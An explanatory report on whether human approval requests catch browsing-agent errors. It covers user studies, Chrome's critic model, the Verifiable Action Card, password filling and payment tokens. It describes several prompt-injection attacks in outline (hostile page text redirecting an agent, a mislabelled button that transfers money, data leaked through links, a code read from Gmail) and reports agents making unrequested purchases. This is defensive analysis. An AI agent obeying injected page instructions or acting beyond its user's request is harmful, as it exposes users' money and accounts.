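This was largely because the prompt didn't repeat the user's restrictions or show the agent's earlier steps, so participants had little chance of working out what the file contained. Another group saw the exact details of the action, the original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. They still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, although the evidence they needed was on the screen. Their median time per decision was 39 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt.

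If users caught Operator's errors at the rates in this study, seven or eight of the 13 would remain with the conventional prompt and about five with the full log. This comparison is rough because each group had only 20 people, and because Hossain and colleagues planted attacks that made the final action look innocent, while many ordinary mistakes are easier to see.

The serious errors in OpenAI's test show the difference. A user can immediately recognise the wrong dish in a food order if the request names the dish. The wrong date on a medication reminder is just as visible, but the user has to remember the right one. When the agent asks to remove the labels from a large batch of emails, the request can look reasonable even if the agent has selected the wrong emails, and the user would have to look through the batch to check.

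People also overlook things when they shop without an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave people tasks on sites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. When a site produced a result that clearly differed from what the person wanted, such as an extra item in the cart, 70% of those working without an agent noticed and corrected it. A detection rate of 98% would therefore require people to check an agent's shopping more carefully than they seem to check their own.

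### Do plans and explanations help?

Many agents show a plan or a log of their steps so users can check the work. This sometimes helps, but a sensible-looking plan can make a wrong result more convincing.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, the system whose action guard decides when to require approval. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once, including one to put a pizza in a shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

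Another task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. This counts as a miss in the detection rate, which includes only errors that people both notice and stop.

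In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, which could explain part of the gap.

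The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and highlighted evidence. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary log (3.6).

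A detection rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is low for people who knew their job was to check. They could search the web freely and spent almost four minutes on each answer. With the ordinary log, those who wrongly accepted an answer spent 252 seconds on average, not much less than the 271 seconds spent by those who caught the error. However, checking a researched answer is harder than comparing a shoe size with the one you asked for, so the detection rate for simple purchases could be higher.

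*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment with 248 people, found a similar problem with plans. Participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. User involvement helped to fix imperfect plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but it didn't bring people's trust into line with the results. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks it made the plan worse.

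Sometimes people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct results, obvious failures or silent defects, which are errors with no visible sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A shopper who checks only the total will likewise miss a wrong shoe size, because different sizes usually cost the same.

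### Why people stop reading

Habituation and over-reliance can lower the detection rate over time. Habituation means people respond less to a signal the more often they see it without anything happening. Over-reliance means they accept a system's output without enough checking, often because it has usually been right.

Researchers studied how people respond to permission screens, consent dialogs and browser warnings long before browsing agents existed. Hossain and colleagues summarise three findings. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles ones they already know. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. But in 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design, so people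 don't ignore all warnings equally.

Users are likely to become habituated to a browsing agent's confirmations, since the right answer is nearly always yes. If the agent improves from one wrong request in 20 to one in 200, the user goes from reading 20 requests per mistake to reading 200. At 16 seconds per request, the median for the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reading 200 requests would take almost an hour, and the user might still miss the mistake.

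It can be reasonable to approve cheap, returnable purchases without reading each request carefully. Returning one pair of shoes may take less time than carefully reading 200 requests. But the same habit carries over to requests that matter, such as one to send an email with a confidential attachment. As agents improve and make fewer mistakes, users may catch a smaller share of them.

The recent studies don't test this directly, because they last minutes and contain far more errors than a user would normally meet. One of Yan's results also suggests that the number of requests isn't the only factor. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself, and people decided only the other ten. Yet they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. They may have assumed that the model had already filtered out the bad requests, although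 the study doesn't show whether they did.

Users can't easily tell how well they are checking an agent's actions. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control, whichever system they used. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it was plausible but hadn't experienced it. This may be because people know only about the failures they noticed. Someone who missed the same mistake several times would report that they had never experienced it.

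### Why a high approval rate proves little

Coding agents are the closest large-scale example of approval requests, because they ask before running commands or changing files and may do so hundreds of times in a session. How often programmers approve these requests depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how carefully they check, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that they aren't reading the requests.

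An approval rate alone doesn't measure how well users catch errors. If an agent makes 100 requests and five are wrong, a user who catches every error approves 95, while a user who never reads the requests approves all 100. A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer whose agent is wrong 3% of the time, or from someone who catches only three in ten errors and whose agent is wrong 10% of the time.

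To measure how often people catch wrong requests, researchers need to know which requests were wrong. Ordinary logs don't record this, so a small experiment with planted errors can show more about how carelessly people approve requests than millions of logged approvals can.

Logs don't show why people approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. A programmer with a deadline may click through requests they would otherwise read. A provider that took these clicks to mean the user wanted fewer requests might stop asking about actions the user had never really considered.

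Some users skip confirmation altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, for example by switching on a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of the 80, the request didn't tell the user what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

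These figures show a drawback of frequent requests that may not be visible in an approval rate. If a programmer turns the requests off, the log may contain no careless approvals because nobody is reviewing anything. The figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since the study doesn't compare the reports with all the sessions in which nothing happened.

Shoppers may behave differently from programmers because a shopping agent asks for approval far less often than a coding agent, and a price is easier to understand than a command. People may also care more when it's their own money. For that reason, one participant in Tang and colleagues' study didn't want an agent to help with shopping at all.

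### Does watching the agent help?

Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops watching. OpenAI noted that watch mode also covered the one prompt injection failure in Operator's tests that the company considered truly concerning. But this protection works only if the user recognises the attack.

Watch mode also has to turn on when it is needed. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer describing how it worked in the Atlas browser. On sensitive sites, Atlas was meant to alert the user, require them to keep the tab active, and pause if they moved away from it. Willison tried this on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application.

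This was an informal test by one person shortly after the browser's launch, and OpenAI has since retired Atlas, so it is weak evidence about current products. OpenAI may not have classed GitHub as sensitive. Switching to another application also leaves the browser tab open, which might have satisfied a narrow reading of the rule. But a bank is clearly a sensitive site, and a user who relied on the description would have expected a warning there.

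Willison compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A user can keep the right tab open while thinking about something else, just as a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing whether people who are present also pay attention. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator in eight others. The supervision was modelled on watch mode, with participants watching recordings of the agent and able to pause the video or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions. The sites contained 16 types of dark pattern.

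Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising an agent, but their detailed results show an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% when supervising. For sites that forced visitors to register, the share who avoided the manipulation fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by nine percentage points.

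The improvement may not come from careful watching. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested, so it may have avoided some without help. Participants also often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping kept them away from the manipulation even if they hadn't recognised it, but it left the task unfinished.

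People supervising the agent tended to follow its path and ignore the rest of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, which sometimes changed too quickly to follow. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

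Attacks are probably even harder to spot. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who worked with compromised agents and found that few noticed anything wrong. Alerts that interrupted their work did help more than a notice at the start, though.

Participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. At other times they mostly accepted what the agent did unless something looked odd. A direct question therefore seems to get more attention than a requirement to stay on the page. However, Yan's results show that people who answer the question may still approve things they never requested.

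Watch mode at least shows the user steps that no confirmation covers, such as opening a link that leaks a line from an email. To stop that leak, the user would have to spot the text inside a long web address and pause the agent before the page began to load.

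## How can an approval request show what will really happen?

Even a user who reads every request carefully depends on the request being accurate. If the model or the web page supplies the wording, the user may approve something other than what the browser then does.

An approval request can misdescribe an action even without an attacker. Suppose a model misreads a shop's page and puts size 44 in the basket instead of size 42. It may then write "size 42" in the approval request, because the request is based on the same misreading. The user sees that this matches the size they asked for and approves.

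Software can check the action before anyone sees a request, as Google's software does in Chrome. It can also build the request from the action itself, as in a research design called the Verifiable Action Card.

### How Chrome vets an action

Google described its design in December 2025, shortly before it released auto browse. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that hostile pages can mislead the model that plans the task, so Chrome doesn't rely on that model alone to choose actions.

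A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planning model proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives some data about the action but not the page's content, so hostile text can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which then proposes a different one. After repeated rejections, the planning model can return control to the user.

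Suppose text on a shoe shop's page leads the agent to propose visiting the user's bank website. The critic compares this proposal with the user's request for shoes and should reject it. The critic is less suited to catching small mistakes, because clicking "Add to basket" fits the request whether the shoes are size 42 or 44. Parker doesn't list what data the critic receives, but says it has less context than the planning model.

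Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. A separate check, which doesn't see untrusted web content either, sorts the relevant sites into two sets. The agent can only read sites in the first set, but it can read, click and type on sites in the second. If a shop's page contains an advert from a site in neither set, Chrome doesn't show the advert to the model. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a variant of the critic first checks whether the site is relevant.

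These limits are looser than the rule Trail of Bits proposed, because Chrome can allow two shops if both are relevant to the task. The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type. Parker explained that Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

Under a fixed rule in Chrome, the agent can open a web address that the model wrote itself only if the address is known and public. The rule is meant to reduce leaks through links, since an address containing a line from someone's email is unlikely to be known already.

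### When Chrome asks the user

Some of Chrome's approval requests also follow fixed rules. Chrome checks site addresses against a list and requests the user's approval before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. The agent also needs permission before it uses Google Password Manager to sign in to a site.

Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, then either ask for permission or ask the user to complete the step. To pause before a purchase, the software has to recognise that a particular click will make one. Checking a site's address against a list gives the same answer every time, but a bank missing from the list wouldn't trigger a request.

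According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand control to the user to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to ask" before it starts a task, sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form or schedules an event. The page also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission and says the user is responsible for such mistakes.

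By August 2026, Google was describing the safeguard more confidently to business customers. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) calls Chrome "the enforcement mechanism" that requires approval before any high-stakes action. This fits the password rule, because the model has no direct access to stored passwords. For purchases, the claim is stronger than the one on the help page, and Berschadski gives no test results to support it.

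If the agent asks the user to complete the payment instead of asking for permission, the user sees the shop's own checkout page. The model then can't introduce an error by summarising the page, though the page itself may still mislead. Google doesn't explain whether the wording of Chrome's permission requests comes from the model or from the action itself.

Google has added another check, the Action Safety Agent, to the browser that Gemini runs in the cloud. Just before an action that would change something, the agent compares the original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. If the action has real-world consequences, the agent asks the user to confirm it.

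### What does Google report about the effect?

Google describes these safeguards but gives no figures for how often the critic stops a hostile action or rejects a harmless one, or how often Chrome asks for approval when it should. It does measure some of this internally. Parker writes that automated systems generate hostile sites to attack the agent, and that engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change.

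Google also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding serious weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025), these include attacks that make the agent act without confirmation, or that take sensitive data without "an effective opportunity for user approval". The word "effective" suggests that a request the user had no real chance to judge might also count as a failure.

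For a sense of what such a check can achieve, the experiment by Hossain and colleagues is more informative. Besides testing approval screens on volunteers, they built a monitor that recorded what an agent actually did, ignored the agent's own account, and compared each action with the user's restrictions. They then let the monitor block actions without asking anyone:

| Agent | Runs with a harmful action, out of 120 hostile runs | Tasks completed, out of 120 harmless runs |
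|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no monitor | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with monitor | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, no monitor | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B, with monitor | 7 | 106 |

Both models are small, and the monitor had a record of every action, which a real product may not have. Chrome's critic also works differently, so its results could be better or worse. But the experiment supports Google's decision to judge actions against the user's goal. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restrictions, the monitor raised three times as many false alarms and caught 30 instead of 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

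### Asking when data moves between sites

Chrome decides which sites the agent may use, but information can still travel between two permitted sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the information itself.

In one design, the browser labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the model summarizes text, the summary keeps that text's labels. Before the agent types labelled text into a different site, the browser stops and asks the user for approval. For example, an agent that had read an insurance number on the insurer's website would need approval to enter it on a clinic's form.

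Wang and colleagues tested five existing AI browsers and six models, mostly on artificial pages, and found that all the browsers sometimes moved data between sites without authorisation. This could happen even without an attack. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page might include content from another site displayed in a frame, then type the summary into the outer page.

In an open-source browser, the new check reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero and increased running time by about 2% to 6%. A transfer the user approves no longer counts as unauthorised, so the zero doesn't show that people would refuse harmful transfers. The check could also produce many approval requests. It treats www.example.com and example.com as different sites, as browsers do, so a request might appear even when the data stays with one company.

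### Reading the details from the action

The Verifiable Action Card addresses the wording of the request directly. In September 2026, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, compared two ways of producing a description:

Usual description = f(page's label, model's text)

Card's description = g(details of the pending action, user's instruction)

Hostile content can influence both inputs to the usual description. The card uses what the browser is about to send and what the user typed, and the researchers assume that a hostile page can't change the browser's own software. The card works in five steps:

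1. The software marks everything that comes from a web page as untrusted, both for the model and for the later checks.
2. Before the agent submits anything, trusted code reads the recipient, amount, destination site and any attached file from the form and the button the agent is about to use.
3. The software looks for the recipient and amount in the user's instruction and raises a warning if it can't find them there.
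4. The browser shows the details in its own window, outside the page, with "Deny" as the default.
5. When the form is sent, the software checks the outgoing details against those the user approved.

The software also raises a warning if the user asked only for information and the agent tries to submit something. This rule should have flagged the Reddit comment in Brave's attack on Comet, because the user had asked for a summary.

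To decide whether an action needs a card, the software looks at how the page is built and ignores the button's label. It checks for submitted forms, submit buttons and keyboard shortcuts that send a message, so pressing a key instead of clicking doesn't avoid the check. The checks don't require another model call, so the card adds almost no delay beyond the time the user takes to decide.

### The same transfer, described twice

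In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The button on the page says "Save draft", but pressing it sends the money to someone else. A request that repeats the page's wording and a card that reads the form describe this action very differently:

| Detail | Request based on the page's wording | Card based on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Save draft | Transfer money |
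| Recipient | Not shown | An outside address the user never mentioned |
| Amount | Not shown | 5,000 |
| Source of the details | Not shown | The page, not the user |
| Warning | None | Elevated risk |

A model that relied on the button's label would write a request much like the first one, and a careful user would have no reason to refuse it. The card shows that money will leave the account, although the user asked only for a draft.

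The card helps only with details it reads. The published version doesn't read product options, so it wouldn't correct the mistaken "size 42" in the shoe order. To catch that mistake, it would need to read the size from the basket, and shops store such options in many ways.

### Approving one exact action

An approval request can become inaccurate if the page changes after the user approves it. The software records the approved recipient and amount, and the card's final check compares them with those in the outgoing request. If either has changed, the software stops the action and shows the card again. The check ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, which don't change who gets the money.

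*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that use email, files and other tools. The computer running the agent carries out an action only if an authorisation covers that exact action, and each authorisation works only once. So approval to send one file to one person wouldn't let the agent send a different file or send the same one twice. Signed payment approvals apply this principle outside the browser.

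This kind of check covers what leaves the browser but not what the recipient does with it. A dishonest shop could still charge more than the approved total. On many shopping sites, the final form doesn't contain the price, because the shop's server calculates it from the basket. The approval card would then have no amount to display or compare, unless it took the total from the page.

The card also doesn't show whether a destination is fraudulent. At Guardio's fake Walmart shop, it would have displayed the site's real address, but the user would still have had to notice that the address wasn't Walmart's. Under the published rules, an unfamiliar destination doesn't trigger a warning by itself.

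### How well did the card work?

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were ordinary tasks such as sending a message or paying an agreed amount. They ran them on local copies of web pages and checked what the server received, so an agent couldn't score by claiming to have finished. The results combine five models:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
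|---|---|---|
| No approval request | 78% | 80% |
| Request based on the page's wording | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without marking page text as untrusted | 0% | 77% |

The usual kind of request barely helped, while the card stopped every attack. The card also had little effect on ordinary tasks, none of which failed because of a wrongful refusal. Agents with the card still reached the harmful step in 76% of attack runs, so the card worked by stopping them before the harmful action took effect, rather than by making the models much harder to mislead.

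The paper gives two ranges for attack success without an approval request, 68–100% and 80–100%. The first covers all five models, while the second leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 68%. The 100% comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven runs.

Irshad and colleagues describe all five models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a closed Google model. Gemini and gpt-oss-120B account for 248 of the 293 runs, and the other three models faced only some of the scenarios. The evidence that the card works equally well with any model is therefore weaker than the row of zeros suggests. The check for changes after approval has even less support, because only one scenario tested it.

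### A simulated person always obeys the warning

The test used a fixed rule in place of human users. With the card, the rule refused whenever the software displayed an elevated-risk warning and approved everything else. The test therefore shows that the card displayed accurate details and raised warnings at the right times, but not that a person would read the details or follow the warnings.

For the usual request, the simulated user followed a different rule and refused only if the request contained one of five words, such as "transfer" or "delete", that wasn't in the user's instruction. Irshad and colleagues argue that the two conditions differed only in the information shown, so the whole drop from 72% to 0% came from more accurate information. But the simulated user had a warning to obey in only one condition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accurate details from the effect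 of the warning.

The ordinary tasks were also easy for the card to recognise, because either they had no outside recipient or the user had supplied the recipient or amount in advance. In everyday shopping, people often don't know the final price. A user might ask for shoes under $100, and the agent might find a pair for $95. If the form contained the price, the published rule would trigger a warning because the number 95 isn't in the user's instruction. If this happened with most purchases, users could get so used to the warning that they ignore it.

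The researchers acknowledge that matching text is a crude way to trace where a detail came from. They suggest following each detail from the page to the action instead, much as Wang and colleagues do, and call for a study with real users.

### Do accurate details help real people?

Hossain and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, although they tested different screens. Each of their four groups received 120 unsafe and 120 safe requests in total:

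| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) |
| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) |
| Exact details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) |

Showing people the exact details reduced unsafe approvals, but they still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. Two thirds of the unsafe requests broke the user's restrictions only when combined with earlier steps.

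The Verifiable Action Card wouldn't reveal such a violation either. If the agent tried to send the auditor raw invoices instead of summary totals, the card would show a recipient the user had named and an action they had requested, with no warning. Google's Action Safety Agent also examines the earlier steps, so it might catch this, but Google gives no figures for this.

The most successful screen in the study repeated the user's restriction word for word and combined the earlier steps with the pending action in a short statement. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user then had to decide whether this broke the restriction. People decided in a median of 33 seconds, about five seconds faster than with the log.

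The improvement over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

Some requests reveal the problem in the action's own details, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. These are the most relevant cases for the attacks the card is meant to stop, and people approved 7 of 40 of them (17.5%) even with the best screen.

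When an approval request states the consequence of an action, people also have to trust that statement. In the user study, the researchers made sure the statements were correct. When they tested the monitor that would have to produce them, it missed 13 of 120 violations, though in six of those cases it reported that it lacked evidence. They next want to test whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

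## Can an agent work without seeing passwords, cards or accounts?

People sometimes approve a wrong action even when the request describes it accurately, but a hostile page at least can't get the agent to pass on a password or card number it never had. Users can enter these details themselves, keep the agent out of their accounts, let a password manager fill in the login, or pay with a substitute card number.

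An agent that never sees the password can still see what is inside the account once it is logged in. Of these four methods, only keeping the agent logged out prevents this.

### Typing the password yourself

In a takeover, the agent waits while the user operates the browser and types the password. When OpenAI launched Operator, it promised that the agent would not collect or screenshot what the user entered during a takeover, including card details.

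This promise is about what OpenAI records. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, so the password still had to pass through them to reach the site, and users couldn't verify that OpenAI kept nothing. When an agent works in the user's own browser, the password goes directly from the user's computer to the site.

The sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser works much like a takeover. ChatGPT pauses while the user enters the password and completes any two-factor steps, such as typing a code from a phone. These details go directly to the remote browser and the model doesn't see them, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The browser then discards the password but keeps the site's cookies.

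After login, cookies keep the session logged in, so an agent at a shoe shop can still read the order history or pay with a stored card without needing the password again.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that users of OpenAI's dots approve a login once rather than at every visit. According to Notebookcheck, users can't end a cloud session from the website itself and have to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

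Hiding the password still limits the damage an attacker can do by misleading the agent. The attacker can misuse the session while it lasts, but doesn't learn a password to use later or try on other sites. Many sites also require the current password before changing it, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to lock the user out. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, OpenAI also requires the user to take over.

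An agent with access to a mailbox can get into many accounts whose passwords it has never seen. Most sites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and an agent signed in to the mailbox could request and open that link. Brave's attack on Comet used a similar route, with a one-time login code that the agent read in Gmail.

Takeover also requires the user to be present, so if an agent reaches a login page while the user is asleep, the task waits until morning. Users may be tempted to avoid the delay by pasting the password into the chat in advance, but OpenAI's protections don't cover passwords in a chat or a document, and the company advises against putting them there.

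### Staying logged out

ChatGPT Atlas offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent didn't use the cookies already in the user's browser, so sites treated it as a new visitor. In the post that Willison quoted, OpenAI's security chief recommended this mode for tasks that didn't need the user's accounts. He thought logged-in browsing was best suited to narrow tasks on sites the user trusted.

Logged-out browsing protects more than takeover does because it keeps the agent out of the user's accounts as well as hiding the password. The attack on Comet would have failed against a logged-out agent because it needed the user's logged-in sessions at Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit.

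Even if the agent never sees passwords, cards or accounts, the provider still receives the request and every page the agent reads, and a hostile page can try to extract whatever the user has written in the chat. Sites also see an IP address, which can show roughly where the user lives if the agent runs on the user's computer.

An agent in this mode cannot do any task that depends on an account, such as answering email, checking a calendar, tracking an order in a shop account, posting on social media, or booking through a clinic's patient portal. It can compare shoe prices well, except where a shop shows member discounts only after login.

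OpenAI's cloud browser had much the same limits in its first weeks. OpenAI explained that when a login stopped a task, ChatGPT could return the page for the user to continue alone. OpenAI presumably added sign-in because too many useful tasks ended this way.

Buying something while logged out can expose the user's card number to the agent. Many shops let visitors order as guests, but a guest has no stored address or card, so someone has to type both. If the agent does it, the model handles a full card number that it would never have needed in a logged-in session. A user who wants to protect both the account and the card has to browse logged out and either take over at the payment step or use a payment token.

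Now that Atlas is retired, users can get a similar effect from the separate browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. The agent starts there without access to any account and gains access only if the user signs in or lets it work through the Chrome extension.

### Letting a password manager fill in the login

A password manager stores a person's logins and types them into websites. Several now do this for agents. 1Password, which makes one, describes how its browser extension works with Anthropic's Claude:

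1. On the login page, the extension suggests a login that the user has saved for that site.
2. The user selects it and authorises the request.
3. The extension fills in the login, and Claude signs in without seeing the password or any one-time code.

For this to work, the software must keep the contents of password fields out of whatever the model receives. A filled field shows only dots in a screenshot, but the password itself is in the page's underlying structure, which many agents read as text.

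Filling is quicker than a takeover, and it offers some protection against fake sites. A password manager normally suggests a login only at the address where the user saved it. It would not have suggested one on Guardio's phishing page, where Comet prompted the user to enter their bank details. The user could still have copied the password by hand, but the missing suggestion would have been a warning.

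In the shoe order described earlier, the agent opened the user's mailbox to fetch a one-time security code. If the password manager generates the code, the agent doesn't need the mailbox for that, but this doesn't work with shops that send their codes by email.

Chrome's own password manager has the same effect. The shop receives the password, as it would from any customer, and the model sees the page that loads next.

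OpenAI's dots have been able to use saved logins since 2 December 2026. With the user's approval, a dot can fill in a login from 1Password or ChatGPT's Password Manager, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Xcelcor adds the password manager on the user's phone as a third option.

These options differ in who stores the password. 1Password is separate from the company that runs the agent. With Chrome's or ChatGPT's password manager, one company supplies both the password store and the model, so the user relies on that company to keep the two separate. Xcelcor also looked for a help page on removing a login from ChatGPT's Password Manager and found none.

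Password filling doesn't work on every site. 1Password warns that sites with a "Sign in with Google" button may not work as intended with Claude, and that filling doesn't support passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. Passkeys resist phishing better than passwords do, but people who have switched to them for safety have to sign in some other way. Once the login succeeds, the agent has the same access to the account as it would if the user had taken over the browser to sign in.

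### Paying with a substitute card number

A payment token is a number that stands in for a card number. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company describes its product as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details and that also requires a security check for every purchase. Buying the running shoes with it takes six steps:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which they only have to do once.
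2. The dot fills the basket and shows the user the shop, the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with their face, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network, such as Visa, issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the token, and the amount appears on the real card.
6. The shop confirms the order.

A purchase can fail at the last step even after the user has approved the payment, so the user should wait for the shop's confirmation, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026).

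The token keeps the real card number from the agent and the shop. A thief who steals the shop's customer records gets only the substitute. The user still has to trust the wallet with the card, since OpenAI's promise of privacy covers the dot and the business.

Financial Express reports that the dot also gives the shop the shipping address and contact details automatically. The shop needs an address to deliver the shoes, but an email address or phone number lets it connect the order with the customer's earlier ones, even if the card number is new each time. A token therefore protects against card theft much better than against profiling.

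The approval in step 3 also has a security benefit. Hostile text can cause a model to act as if the user had already agreed, but it can't produce the user's face or fingerprint. CIOL reports that the transaction can't proceed without this check. Purchases through the wallet therefore pause for approval even if the model fails to request it.

This holds only if the agent pays through the wallet. If the agent is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, it can place an order there without using the wallet, and the user must again rely on the agent's training. A user who wants every purchase to require the check would need to remove stored cards from the shop accounts the agent can use.

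A face scan also confirms only who approved, and a user can pass it without reading the total. In Yan's simulation, some people approved travel insurance they hadn't requested, and a scan might not have stopped them.

### Should a token work only once?

Tokens can have tighter limits than a card. OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025 with the payment company Stripe. Stripe's tokens were valid only for a specific merchant and basket total, according to Finextra's *OpenAI and Stripe team on ChatGPT payments*. If a user approved $95, the shop couldn't use the token to charge $120, and a thief couldn't use it at another shop.

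Neither The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* nor Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) mentions such a limit on the new wallet's tokens, though the card network may still apply one.

Instant Checkout required shops to accept orders through a special connection to ChatGPT. According to Quartz (2026), few did, partly because OpenAI charged a 4% fee on each sale, and OpenAI discontinued the feature in March 2026. The new wallet's tokens work in a shop's existing checkout, so in principle an agent can use them at far more shops.

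Many purchases may still fail. According to Help Net Security, fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases because shops have spent years tuning them to stop automated buyers. The user may then approve a payment, see it declined and have to order the shoes themselves. Engadget reports that Amazon, Delta and United Airlines have banned agent purchases. Also, only users in the United States can use the wallet.

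To reduce accidental blocking, OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their requests so that sites can verify where they come from. This slightly reduces privacy, because the shop learns that the customer is using an agent and which company runs it.

### Signing one exact purchase

In a dispute over a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, a shop or a bank would have to trust whoever kept the record of the user's approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, uses digital signatures to reduce the need for this trust. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check which key produced it and whether the document has changed since.

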